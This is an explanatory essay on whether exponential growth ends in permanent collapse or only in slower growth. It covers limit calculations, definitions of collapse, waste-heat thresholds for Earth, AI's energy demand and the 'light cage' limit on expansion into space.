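# Does Exponential Growth End in Permanent Collapse or Only in Slower Growth?

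## The argument from growth to collapse, and the terms it uses

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage in each unit of time, so the quantity doubles at regular intervals. The astrobiologists Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) estimate in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that world energy use grew in roughly this way between 1850 and 2015, at about 2.6% a year. Growth of one or two percent a year is modest over a decade but enormous over centuries. At 2% a year, a quantity doubles every 35 years and is about 400 million times larger after 1,000 years. A town of 10,000 people would grow to about four trillion in that time.

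Nothing on a finite planet can grow exponentially forever, and few people who have looked at the arithmetic dispute this. Some writers conclude that a growing civilization must crash and may never recover, while others conclude only that growth must slow. Much of the debate comes from astronomy, because a general rule that growing civilizations destroy themselves would help explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of other civilizations.

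### How long until a limit

The growth rate, r, is the fraction by which a quantity grows each year, so r is 0.02 for growth of 2%. The doubling time is about 0.69 divided by r, since 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, the German astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner (1975) used the example of human population, which was growing by 2% a year in 1972. At that rate, it would double every 35 years and grow tenfold every 115.

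A physical limit is a ceiling that comes from natural law or from a finite stock or flow, such as the fuel in the oceans or the heat a planet can shed into space. A quantity that starts at size N₀ and grows at rate r reaches N₀e^(rt) after t years. Putting the limit in place of the final size and solving for t gives the time left:

t = (1/r) × ln(limit / present size)

The time until growth reaches a limit is ln(limit / present size) divided by the growth rate. Making the limit a thousand times larger adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the logarithm. At 2% a year, that delays reaching the limit by 6.9 / 0.02, or about 350 years, which is about ten more doublings. The delay is the same whether the original limit was ten times the present size or ten million times. Halving the growth rate doubles the whole wait.

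Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the formula to energy. By their figures, the Sun's entire output is about 19 trillion times humanity's current energy use, but if that use grew 2% a year, it would match the Sun's output in about 1,500 years. At 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, it would take about 200 years.

| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Years to a limit 1,000 times present size | Years to a limit 1 million times present size | Years until energy use equals the Sun's output |
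|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 1,380 | 2,760 | 6,110 |
| 1% | 69 years | 690 | 1,380 | 3,060 |
| 2% | 35 years | 345 | 690 | 1,530 |
| 7% | 10 years | 99 | 197 | 437 |

Finite stocks run out on a similar schedule. What empties a stock is the running total of past use, and adding up that total gives a slightly different formula:

t = (1/r) × ln(1 + r × stock / present yearly use)

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, could fuel fusion reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough of it to meet energy demand at the present rate for about 25 billion years. If energy use grew by 2% a year, the same deuterium would last about 1,000 years.

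The formula gives a date only for a fixed r, so none of these numbers is a forecast. The dates depend heavily on the value chosen. Von Hoerner's calculations put several limits between about 2020 and 2050. When Mullan and Haqq-Misra repeated them with four more decades of data, many of the dates moved to the 2300s and 2400s, largely because population and energy use had been growing more slowly.

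### Smooth and rough approaches

The carrying capacity of an environment is the largest population or amount of activity that it can support indefinitely. Mullan and Haqq-Misra credit technology with raising Earth's carrying capacity for humans enough for the population to grow from just under a billion at the end of the eighteenth century to more than seven billion. An argument about the next several thousand years therefore has to rest on limits that technology cannot raise.

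Logistic growth begins exponentially and slows smoothly to zero as it nears the carrying capacity. If N is the present size and K the carrying capacity, then

growth per year = r × N × (1 − N/K)

While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero. A population that starts at a thousandth of the carrying capacity, with r at 2% a year, would reach that capacity after about 345 years of pure exponential growth. Under logistic growth, it would be only halfway there by then and would need another 150 years to reach 95%. The two curves still stay within roughly 5% of each other for the first two centuries.

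A long record of steady growth is therefore weak evidence about how the growth will end, since the same record is compatible with very different futures. For example, Mullan and Haqq-Misra found that a logistic curve also fits the historical energy data adequately. They gave the curve a ceiling of 2,000 exajoules a year, about three times present use. That is far below the level at which waste heat, the heat that all used energy eventually becomes, would matter to the climate. They had no physical or historical reason for that ceiling and offered the curve only as an illustration.

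Overshoot is a rise above the carrying capacity. A population can stay above it for a while by using up a stock, such as soil or timber, but must later fall because the environment cannot support the excess indefinitely. The fall may be small. A plateau is a lasting state of roughly constant size that a population or an economy reaches without a crash.

### What counts as a collapse

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity includes social ranks, specialized occupations, central control and the size of the territory under one government. A level is established if it has lasted, or been building, for more than one or two generations, so Tainter counts the end of Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt at empire-building rather than a collapse.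 A loss is rapid if it happens within a few decades, and a slower loss is a decline.

Jared Diamond, the geographer who popularized the subject with his book *Collapse* (2005), defines collapse more broadly as a drastic fall in population, complexity or both, over a considerable area and for an extended time. Resilience's *Energy and ecology*, an essay on why societies succeed and fail, applies nearly the same wording to Easter Island.

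The two definitions can classify the same case differently. Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up in 2181 BC, and order began to return about fifty years later. That was a collapse by Tainter's definition, but it is doubtful by Diamond's, because fifty years may not be long enough. A region that lost most of its people over three centuries would have collapsed by Diamond's definition, which sets no speed, but only declined by Tainter's. The University of British Columbia's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* argues that if collapse is just the loss of hierarchy and central government, then the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century was a collapse, and one most people would celebrate. It proposes asking instead whether a society has lost its collective capacity to meet its people's basic needs.

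For the argument about growth, collapse can be defined as a large and fairly rapid loss of population, social complexity, or both. Since either can fall without the other, a claim of collapse must specify which one fell and what ended. A state can end while its culture thrives. After northern invaders sacked the Western Chou capital in 771 BC, China lacked effective political unity for more than five centuries, yet Tainter points out that Confucius wrote and rival schools of philosophy flourished during that time. Greece lost much more after about 1200 BC. The Mycenaean palaces fell and writing disappeared. The number of occupied settlements dropped from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 40 in the eleventh, and estimates of the population loss range from 75 to 90%. Greeks still survived, and their descendants built the cities of the classical age, whereas extinction, the end of a species,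 would leave no descendants to rebuild.

A collapse is permanent if nobody ever regains the earlier level, neither the survivors nor any successor society. The Hittite state in Anatolia ended around 1200 BC and never came back, but within a few centuries an unrelated people, the Phrygians, had an empire in the same region. The collapse was therefore permanent for the Hittite state but not for organized society in Anatolia. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, write that resource depletion has led to the "permanent collapse" of human populations in many documented cases, and add that such populations may persist in smaller numbers. Those are local losses, which growth elsewhere can outweigh. For civilization as a whole, permanent collapse would mean that nobody anywhere ever regains the earlier level. History cannot directly show that this has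 happened, because it can only show that a recovery has not come yet.

### The argument in five premises

In these terms, the argument for permanent collapse runs as follows:

1. Growth continues at a constant rate.
2. A fixed limit exists.
3. Growth does not slow before it reaches the limit.
4. Meeting the limit causes a crash.
5. No one, survivor or successor, can undo the crash.

Therefore a growing civilization ends in permanent collapse.

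Premise 1 has to mean that growth tends to continue at a constant rate until something interferes, because if it meant that growth continues for ever, it would contradict premise 2. Under premise 3, nothing interferes in time: birth rates do not fall, scarce resources do not become too expensive, and no government acts. This is a claim about behaviour, which the existence of a limit does not establish. Even Nachtrieb and Smith, whose projections assume a constant growth rate, list several things that might slow the growth of AI's energy demand first, including higher electricity prices and more efficient hardware.

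Premise 4 is a further assumption, because a civilization could grow at full speed up to a ceiling and then stop. Von Hoerner's advice that "you better stop growing when you hit the ceiling" assumes that stopping is possible. The best reason to doubt an orderly stop is that there is little warning. A quantity growing at 2% a year reaches a tenth of its limit 115 years before it reaches the limit itself, and half only 35 years before. Institutions that take decades to change could easily respond too late. But a late response might cause anything from a brief shortage to a catastrophe, and the growth rate alone does not determine which.

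Premise 5 also needs its own evidence, about what survivors would have left to work with. The probabilities of the premises multiply, so someone who gives premises 3, 4 and 5 each an 80% chance of being true if the earlier premises are true should put the chance of permanent collapse at about 50%.

### A limit on size does not fix the path

Premise 2 by itself proves that the highest possible average growth rate falls towards zero as the period gets longer. Suppose a quantity is now N₀, will be N(t) after t years, and can never exceed K. Its average growth rate over those t years is (1/t) × ln(N(t)/N₀), which can be at most (1/t) × ln(K/N₀). This maximum shrinks as t increases because ln(K/N₀) is fixed. If K is a thousand times the present size, growth can average at most 0.69% a year over 1,000 years and 0.069% over 10,000.

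Very different histories pass this test. A population could level off at half of K, close half of the remaining gap to K every century and never quite stop growing, swing forever between a tenth and nine tenths of K, or climb to K, crash and stay down. The limit rules out endless exponential growth but does not determine which of these happens.

Goff observes in *Limits to Growth* that the oldest version of the argument still holds if the limit rises, as long as it rises more slowly than exponentially. Expansion into space raises the limit this slowly, because the volume of a sphere whose edge moves no faster than light grows at most with the cube of time.

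A finite stock sets a stricter limit. If a civilization burns a fuel that nothing replenishes, its total use is limited, so its yearly use cannot stay level forever and must eventually fall towards zero. The fall may be gradual, though, and another source may replace the fuel.

### Who has argued what

The oldest version of the argument is from Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman and economist. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he argued that population, if unchecked, multiplies by a constant factor while food supply grows only by equal amounts. As Goff explains, food per person then falls to subsistence level, where further population growth becomes impossible. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, treats this as a balancing feedback, in which more people means less food for each, which brings the population back down. Population under such a feedback tends to settle,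 although an overshoot would lead to a later and possibly sharp decline. Malthus expected population to level off in misery rather than collapse permanently.

Von Hoerner expected "some drastic change" within decades, which people would either bring about by great effort or undergo with great suffering. But von Hoerner did not accept premise 5, and thought that a civilization that failed would eventually get another chance, or that some other species would after a worse catastrophe. Von Hoerner thought stagnation, in which a society is so intent on stability that it no longer develops, might be irreversible.

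Colin McInnes went further in 2002 with an argument about the "light cage", the radius at which constant growth would require a colonized sphere to expand faster than light. According to Wiley's summary in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), population density rises beyond that point until society collapses, and the survivors may have too few resources ever to try again. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) instead describes McInnes's collapse as ending in extinction. In both accounts, a civilization that slows its growth in time avoids the crash, so even this version of the argument depends on premise 3.

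Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that civilizations which cannot sustain exponential growth either slow down or collapse, and that either outcome could explain why none has visibly filled the galaxy. They think it is unclear whether humanity's unsustainable development will bring a global collapse. Wiley is more sceptical of collapse. Human population already appears to be levelling off, long before any travel to the stars, which counts against premise 3. Wiley argues that if people did settle other solar systems, the distances would keep one society's collapse from spreading to the others, so each new settlement would improve the odds that someone survives.

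## How soon heat would limit energy use on Earth

If a civilization with fusion power increased its energy use by 2% a year, the deuterium in the oceans would last about 1,000 years, but the heat from using it would severely damage life on Earth in about 300. Heat is therefore a strong candidate for the fixed limit in premise 2. Better technology cannot remove this limit as long as people use the energy on Earth.

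### Why used energy becomes heat

Energy cannot be destroyed, and nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, estimates that society loses about two-thirds of it as heat immediately, in engines, power stations and appliances. The remaining third does something useful before it also turns into heat. A car's motion becomes heat in the brakes, the tyres and the air. Lamplight warms the walls that absorb it, and a computer chip turns almost all of its electricity into heat. A little energy stays stored for a while, for example in the chemical bonds of refined metal, but too little to matter.

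Greater efficiency helps only if it reduces total energy use. An efficient lamp gives more light per joule, but each joule still ends up as heat. Chaisson adds that efficiency can backfire, since people with fuel-efficient cars tend to drive them more.

The Earth is surrounded by vacuum, so heat can leave it only as radiation, most of it infrared. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) puts this outflow at about 10¹⁷ watts, which almost exactly balances what arrives from the Sun. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero, measured in kelvin (K). The Earth's surface averages 288 K. If it warmed by 1%, or about 3 K (3°C), it would radiate about 4% more.

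When people release extra heat, the Earth gains more heat than it radiates to space, so it warms. It radiates more as it warms, and the warming stops when the outflow matches the inflow. Greenhouse gases warm the Earth differently, by obstructing the outflow. Even if nobody emitted any more carbon dioxide, waste heat would keep growing with energy use.

### The balance equation and two thresholds

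Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, write this balance for an average square metre of the planet's surface:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

The left side is the heat coming in. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and dividing it by 4 averages it over the whole globe, including the night side. A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3, and Q is waste heat. The right side is the heat going out, where T is the surface temperature, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and τ allows for the greenhouse effect. Today τ is about 0.61, so the net loss to space is about 61% of what the surface radiates.

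Waste heat from energy use is a negligible cause of global warming today. Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and waste heat adds only 0.04. The greenhouse gases that people have put into the air have an effect equivalent to 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times that of waste heat.

Dividing the equation with waste heat by the same equation without it removes τ and gives the new temperature relative to the old one, T₀:

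T/T₀ = (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

Balbi and Lingam use two warming thresholds. The lower is about 6 K, because ecological simulations by other researchers suggest that a fast rise of that size could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. The upper is about 42 K, which would raise the surface to roughly 330 K. Around that temperature, large amounts of water vapour reach the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks it apart, and the planet begins to lose its oceans to space.

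A warming of 6 K is about 2% of 288 K. Since 1.02⁴ is 1.082, Q must be 8.2% of 238, or about 20 watts per square metre, which is 490 times today's 0.04. The same steps for 42 K, about 15% of 288 K, give 178 watts per square metre. The years in this table are calculations from the equation, starting from present energy use:

| Warming | Waste heat needed (watts per square metre) | Multiple of today's | Years at 2% growth | Years at 1% growth |
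|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 20 | 490 | 310 | 620 |
| 42 K | 178 | 4,500 | 420 | 840 |

Balbi and Lingam estimate that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by around 1% a year. They count from the start of exponential growth, which they place around 1800 for humanity, so part of that time has already passed.

Even if the Earth could tolerate ten times as much heat as the equation implies, these dates would be only about 115 years later at 2% growth. Doubling the permitted warming from 6 K to 12 K, the threshold Mullan and Haqq-Misra used, adds about 40 years. At 12 K, heat stress would make large regions uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals.

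The equation probably underestimates the warming, because it leaves out feedbacks in which warming causes further warming. Balbi and Lingam compared it with a detailed climate simulation of waste heat in the industrial regions of America and Europe. The equation gave 0.36 K of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The gap is much wider at high temperatures. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) examines climate models of the runaway greenhouse, in which water vapour traps heat that evaporates more water until the oceans are gone. In those models, 10 to 21% more sunlight is enough to start this process. That corresponds to 24 to 50 watts per square metre of waste heat, far less than the 178 in the table, and growth of 2% a year would reach that level in about 320 to 360 years. The catastrophic threshold may therefore follow the 6 K threshold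 by a few decades rather than a century.

### Growth rates and published dates

The growth rate matters far more than any of this. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, studied world energy use, which rose from 4.95 to 20.16 terawatts (trillions of watts) between 1965 and 2024. The best-fitting exponential curve grows by 2.01% a year, but a straight line that rises by 0.244 terawatts a year fits the data equally well. On the line, energy use is now growing by about 1.2% a year, and that percentage keeps falling. The exponential curve reaches the 6 K threshold in about 310 years, while the line takes about 41,000.

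Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed. The first and last years of Gurovich's data imply average growth of 2.4% a year, higher than the rate from the best-fitting curve, because growth was fastest early in the period. A rate of 2% describes the past six decades fairly well but may already be too high.

An assumed growth rate can make an estimate of this limit badly wrong, as it did for von Hoerner in 1975. Von Hoerner thought the Earth could warm by only about 1 °C before sea level, clouds and rainfall changed severely. That allowed waste heat equal to 1.2% of incoming sunlight, or 317 times the energy use of the time. At 7% growth a year, energy use would reach that limit in 82 years. But 7% was the growth rate of Western energy use, and von Hoerner applied it to the whole world. World energy use roughly tripled between 1972 and 2024, whereas at 7% a year it would have grown about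 38-fold.

The best-known version of the argument comes from Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy calculates that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He chose 2.3% because it makes energy use grow exactly tenfold every century. He writes that the result illustrates how absurd it is to extend past growth rates blindly, and is "in no way" a prediction. In an earlier version, Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), he called the assumptions "deeply flawed" and said that this was the whole point. Murphy expects energy use to peak and then decline, possibly within decades, as fossil fuels run down.

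Economists can accept this part without agreeing with Murphy's wider conclusions about economic growth. A critical post on the economics blog Noahpinion accepts that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would boil the Earth in 400 years.

Published estimates range from 67 years to more than 400, but most of this difference disappears when they all use the same growth rate and start from present energy use. The last column of the table below shows the estimates recalculated this way.

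| Estimate | What counts as the limit | Growth rate used | Published time | Years from now at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Hoerner | 1 °C of warming | 7% | 82 years | 230 |
| Chaisson | 3 °C of warming | 2% | 280 years | 270 |
| Abbot and Malani | Runaway greenhouse | 2.3% | About 300 years | 320–360 |
| Murphy | Boiling point of water | 2.3% | Just over 400 years | 470 |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | Boiling point of water | 15% | 67 years | 500 |

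The remaining spread comes almost entirely from how much warming each author allows. On the physics they nearly agree.

### The 67-year estimate

Nachtrieb and Smith get their 67 years by assuming that all of the world's energy use, 633 exajoules a year, grows as fast as AI's electricity demand has recently grown, at 15% a year. Yet by their own figures, AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Electricity, at roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, is about a sixth of the world's total energy use, so AI's share of all energy was about a quarter of one percent.

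If only that share grows at 15%, AI would take about 40 years to use as much energy as the whole world uses now. The 67-year calculation starts from the world's current use, so boiling would be about 107 years away rather than 67. By Balbi and Lingam's equation, the 6 K threshold would be about 81 years away rather than 41. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) rightly objects that the Earth would become uninhabitable well before it boiled, but it mistakes the 633 exajoules for the demand of data centres alone.

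The correction is smaller than one might expect, because a small starting share adds only a few doublings. The weak point of the estimate is that it needs 15% growth to last 81 years, or more than 17 doublings of AI's energy use, to reach the 6 K threshold. Nachtrieb and Smith rely on a record that starts in 2015, covers fewer than two doublings, and measures capacity at all data centres, not just those that run AI. At present, 15% growth in AI's share adds only about 0.04 percentage points to the growth of world energy use.

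Nachtrieb and Smith mention that this growth might slow because the industry is shifting from training models to running them, which takes less energy per task, and because developers may run short of human-written text to train on. Like von Hoerner, they apply the growth rate of a fast-growing part of the world's energy use to the whole. The growth of such a part usually slows before it becomes the whole, although physics doesn't require it to.

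Their simulation of energy supply has a different problem. It models AI's energy demand, which grows at 15%, separately from other demand, and fusion meets both until the deuterium runs out in 2200. According to the heat calculation, the oceans would have boiled about 70 years earlier.

### Using more energy without heating the Earth

Using sunlight for energy would delay the limit, because sunlight heats the Earth whether or not anyone uses it. A solar panel adds heat only if it is darker than the ground it covers, and so absorbs light that the ground would have reflected back to space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfectly black and perfectly efficient panel adds 0.3 watts of heat for every watt it captures, if the surface beneath it reflected 30% of the light. For the same energy use, this cuts the heating to less than a third and postpones the 6 K threshold by about 60 years at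 2% growth.

Real solar panels do less well. A black panel that turns 20% of sunlight into electricity would add 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, which is still less than a coal plant adds. According to Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, a typical coal plant gives off two units of heat for every unit of electricity, and nuclear plants are no better. The electricity then becomes heat too, which brings the total to three units. A solar panel no darker than the ground would add no heat. Wind and hydroelectric power also draw on sunlight that the Earth has already absorbed, but Balbi and Lingam leave open whether they could supply an ever-growing demand.

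Solar power also has a limit. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that all the sunlight reaching the Earth, captured with perfect efficiency, would supply about 8,600 times present energy use, a level that growth of 2% a year would reach in about 450 years. Do the Math more practically assumes that panels cover all the land and are 20% efficient. They would produce about 7,000 terawatts, roughly 350 times present use, and growth of 2% would reach that in about 290 years. A society that ran only on sunlight would therefore run out of room for panels at about the time that a society running on fusion got dangerously hot. Running out of room would stop energy use from growing without itself causing damage, but nothing physical would stop people with plenty of fusion fuel from overheating the planet.

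Another option is to shade the Earth. Balbi and Lingam mention reflective particles in the atmosphere, sunshades in space, and even moving the planet to a wider orbit. Blocking about 8% of sunlight would offset the waste heat that causes 6 K of warming, so energy use could double once more, which takes 35 years at 2% growth. Abbot and Malani argue that even blocking all sunlight would delay the limit only slightly. That is true if the limit is boiling, since by then waste heat would far exceed sunlight. Blocking all sunlight would delay the 6 K threshold by about 130 years, but the Earth would be dark and no plants would grow outdoors. Shading is much more useful to a society whose energy use has stopped growing, because a fixed sunshade can offset a fixed amount of heat for as long as someone maintains it.

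The third way to avoid the heat limit is to use the energy away from Earth. Equipment in orbit can radiate its heat directly into space, and *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests moving energy-intensive work such as AI data centres there. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has already applied for permission to launch data centres. Abbot and Malani agree that moving industry off the planet might avoid the limit, even if people stayed on Earth.

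Moving industry into space lets total energy use keep growing only if the added energy is used there. Chaisson points out that sunlight collected in orbit and beamed down would still add heat to Earth, and that adding 4% to the sunlight the Earth absorbs would warm the surface by about 3 °C. A data centre in orbit can send down its results, which carry almost no energy, but heating, transport and farming for people on Earth have to release their heat on Earth, so energy use on the ground must still level off.

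### Which futures the physics excludes

Balbi and Lingam describe three futures that fit their model. A civilization may keep growing past the thresholds and go extinct, typically within 1,000 years. It may slow to near-zero growth or let its energy use shrink. Or it may expand into space and release its heat there.

Physics allows all three outcomes but rules out a fourth, in which energy use on Earth grows by 1% or more a year for another thousand years, the resulting heat stays on Earth, and the planet remains habitable. This establishes premise 2 for energy use on Earth, but not premise 3, that growth fails to slow in time, or premise 4, that reaching the limit causes a crash.

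Extinction is physically possible, but people would have to keep building power stations at the usual pace for about a century while ecosystems failed around them. Energy use has to grow another ninefold to raise warming from 6 K to 42 K, which takes about 110 years at 2% a year. If the runaway greenhouse sets in as early as the climate models suggest, the interval could be as short as a decade or so, and this objection would be much weaker. Balbi and Lingam note that growth might cause a collapse short of extinction. The survivors would use less energy, which would reduce the heating.

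The economists Curtis and Lugauer built a model with this kind of feedback. Economic output produces heat, and heat reduces both output and productivity growth. When output per unit of heat never improves, the economy stagnates at a small fraction of the size it would otherwise have reached, but it "does not necessarily collapse". This is only weak evidence against a crash, because the model leaves out tipping points and could not have produced an extinction. Its damage formula can never reduce output to zero, however hot the planet gets, and it holds population constant. Its dates are also unreliable. It projects that waste heat will warm the Earth by 1 to 2 K by 2100, whereas Balbi and Lingam's equation gives about 0.05 K at 2% growth. The model does illustrate that heat damage can slow the growth that causes it.

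Levelling off at a high level of energy use is compatible with the physics. The planet continuously radiates waste heat away, so the heat does not build up from year to year as carbon dioxide does. A civilization that used 100 times as much energy as today, and then stopped growing, would warm the Earth by about 1.2 K and no further. Balbi and Lingam write that any continuing growth would presumably breach the thresholds eventually. This is true of growth at any constant percentage, since even 0.1% a year reaches the 6 K threshold in about 6,200 years, but not of growth that keeps slowing towards a ceiling.

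Slower growth would also delay a runaway greenhouse. Abbot and Malani consider a world in which population stops growing while income and energy efficiency continue to rise at their historical rates. Energy use then grows by 0.53% a year, and they estimate that the runaway greenhouse is 1,500 to 2,000 years away. Their published formula gives about 1,300 to 1,450 years. Either way, society would have many centuries to notice the warming and respond.

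Of the three futures, only expansion into space could let total energy use keep growing far past the Earth's limit. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra et al., 2025) compares ten detailed scenarios for humanity 1,000 years from now. In nine of them, energy use is at most about 33 times today's, far below the level that would warm the Earth by 6 K, although most of the nine include activity elsewhere in the solar system. In the tenth, a civilization that draws on resources from Mercury to the edge of the solar system uses about 17,000 times as much energy as humanity does today.

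## Whether expansion into space escapes the limits

A civilization that moves its industry off the Earth escapes the heat limit but soon faces others. If its energy use grew by 1% a year, it would need the Sun's entire output in about 3,060 years, and after that only other stars could supply more. In *Future Exponential Economic Growth in Space*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones accepts that the Sun's output is a hard limit. He calculates that a civilization already using all the sunlight falling on Earth would reach that limit after 779 years of growth at 2.8%, or 1,967 years at 1.1%. He argues that humanity could then settle the Galaxy and keep growing exponentially.

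Expanding into space can't sustain exponential growth forever, because a civilization can't spread faster than light. It could keep expanding for millions of years, but its annual percentage growth would have to fall. If it grew 1% a year, that rate would have to start falling by the time the civilization reached a radius of 300 light-years, which is tiny compared with a galaxy 100,000 light-years across.

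### Emigration to other stars

In 1975, von Hoerner rejected emigration into space as a cure for overcrowding. The world's population was then growing by 74 million a year, so Earth would have had to launch 200,000 people every day to keep the population level. Von Hoerner guessed that the nearest stars with pleasant planets were 18 light-years away, about a million times as far as Mars. The best ship he thought feasible, designed by the physicist Freeman Dyson and propelled by hydrogen bomb explosions, would reach a thirtieth of the speed of light and take more than 1,000 years for the round trip.

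He also thought that any species would surely master medicine long before it could build starships. Because medicine lowers death rates and so causes crowding, every civilization would have to solve its population problem at home.

Von Hoerner then supposed that he was wrong about the technology and that people could travel at almost the speed of light. A population growing by 2% a year would have to settle a volume of space that also grew by 2% a year. He credited the astronomer Frank Drake with pointing out that the edge of this volume would have to move at the speed of light once it was about 150 light-years away. By von Hoerner's count, the volume would then contain 30,000 habitable planets, and people would crowd them all within 500 years.

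He mistook the volume of the sphere, 500,000 cubic parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years), for the number of stars in it. His own estimate of the density of stars gives about 31,000 stars and 1,900 habitable planets, so emigration would postpone the crisis by about 380 years instead of 500.

### The light cage

Colin McInnes gave the argument its general form in 2002 and named the critical radius the light cage. Suppose a civilization fills a sphere of radius R and keeps its population density constant. Its population is then proportional to the volume of the sphere, and so to R³. If the population grows as e^(rt), the radius must grow as the cube root of that:

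R = R₀ × e^(rt/3)

R₀ is the starting radius. The speed of the edge is the rate at which R increases:

speed of the edge = (r/3) × R

The edge therefore has to move faster as the sphere gets bigger. Setting its speed equal to the speed of light, c, gives the radius of the light cage:

R = 3c/r

Light travels one light-year per year, so growth of 1% a year gives 3/0.01, or 300 light-years. Growth of 2% gives the 150 light-years that von Hoerner found.

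The time until the civilization reaches the cage is (3/r) × ln(R/R₀). McInnes started with a sphere the size of the Earth. A radius of 300 light-years is about 450 billion times the Earth's radius, and the natural logarithm of 450 billion is 26.8. Multiplying by 3/0.01 gives about 8,000 years.

McInnes used the speed of light because nothing can exceed it, but real settlers would be much slower. Wiley assumes that ships fly at a tenth of the speed of light and that colonies spend about as long preparing the next voyage as the last one took. The frontier then advances at about 0.05c, which shrinks the cage to 15 light-years. The civilization would reach that limit after about 7,000 years, not much sooner than at light speed, because the time depends only logarithmically on the speed.

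Only 52 stars lie within 15 light-years of Earth, and Wiley expects that few of them could support people. Ships could probably reach any of the 52 in a single voyage from Earth, so the first wave might fill the whole cage at once. Wiley concludes that, on McInnes's model, interstellar travel would hardly relieve population pressure even at the start.

Wiley's speed may be optimistic for ships with people on board. Centauri Dreams' *Spatial-Temporal Variance Explanation for the Fermi Paradox* (2022) suggests 0.05 to 0.15c for ships with fusion engines but only 0.01 to 0.03c for world ships, on which generations of passengers would live and die. Even if world ships never paused between voyages, growth of 1% a year would give a cage of 3 to 9 light-years. Jones counts ten stars within 9 light-years, and there are none within 3.

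### What the sphere is full of

The estimate of 8,000 years assumes that the whole 300-light-year sphere, including the empty space between the stars, would hold as many people per cubic kilometre as the Earth does when its interior is counted. At that density, the sphere would contain about 7 × 10⁴⁴ people, and their bodies would weigh more than ten billion times as much as all the stars in it. A growing population would run out of matter for human bodies thousands of years before McInnes's date.

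A constant number of people per star is a more realistic assumption. Wiley gives the density of stars near the Sun as 0.004 per cubic light-year, so a sphere with a radius of 300 light-years contains about 450,000 stars. If each star supports as many people as Earth does now, the population can grow 450,000-fold before it reaches the cage. At 1% a year, this takes ln(450,000)/0.01, or about 1,300 years. This is a calculation from Wiley's star density, not a published estimate. The radius of the cage is still 300 light-years, because the formula 3c/r doesn't depend on density.

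Nachtrieb and Smith base their calculation on starlight instead of population. They assume that a civilization uses all the light of every star it has reached, and they call the point at which it would have to expand faster than light the "Asimov Limit". At 1% growth, their formula puts this limit about 4,400 years away. This is the sum of the 3,060 years until the civilization needs all of the Sun's light and the same 1,300 years for that need to grow 450,000-fold. At 15% growth, the limit would be about 240 years away and the cage would have a radius of 20 light-years.

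The next table applies each way of counting to three combinations of growth rate and speed. The last three columns give the years from now until growth reaches the cage.

| Growth rate and speed of the edge | Radius of the cage | Earth's density everywhere | One Earth population per star | All the light of every star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, speed of light | 300 light-years | 8,000 | 1,300 | 4,400 |
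| 1%, 0.05c | 15 light-years | 7,100 | 400 | 3,500 |
| 2%, speed of light | 150 light-years | 3,900 | 550 | 2,100 |

A civilization might get more energy from a star by consuming its matter than by collecting its light, and *Projections of Earth's technosphere* discusses hypothetical civilizations that do this. But even if engineers could turn the Sun's entire mass into energy with no losses, energy use growing 1% a year from today's level would exhaust that supply in about 5,600 years.

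The choice of what to count also affects how dangerous the cage is. A civilization that reaches the cage can no longer grow at the old rate without becoming denser, but a higher density may be harmless. If each star supports only a population the size of Earth's at that point, the star's light could still supply about 19 trillion times the energy that humanity uses now. Growth of 1% a year would take at least another 3,000 years to use that up. A civilization that already used all the starlight would face a shortage at once. McInnes's argument therefore depends on how much crowding a society can survive, as well as on the speed of light.

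### Growth after the cage

Suppose a civilization reaches the cage at 300 light-years and its population keeps growing by 1% a year. Over the next 1,000 years, the population grows about 22,000-fold. The edge moves outwards at the speed of light, so the radius increases to 1,300 light-years and the volume grows 81-fold. Density therefore rises about 270-fold. The rise would actually be closer to 500-fold, because the Galaxy is a disc only about 1,000 light-years thick and the sphere would extend beyond it. Density cannot keep rising forever, so growth at 1% has to end.

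It can end gently if growth follows the supply of resources. When the edge moves at a steady speed, the radius is proportional to the time, t, and the resources inside are proportional to t³. The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by the total:

growth rate = 3t²/t³ = 3/t

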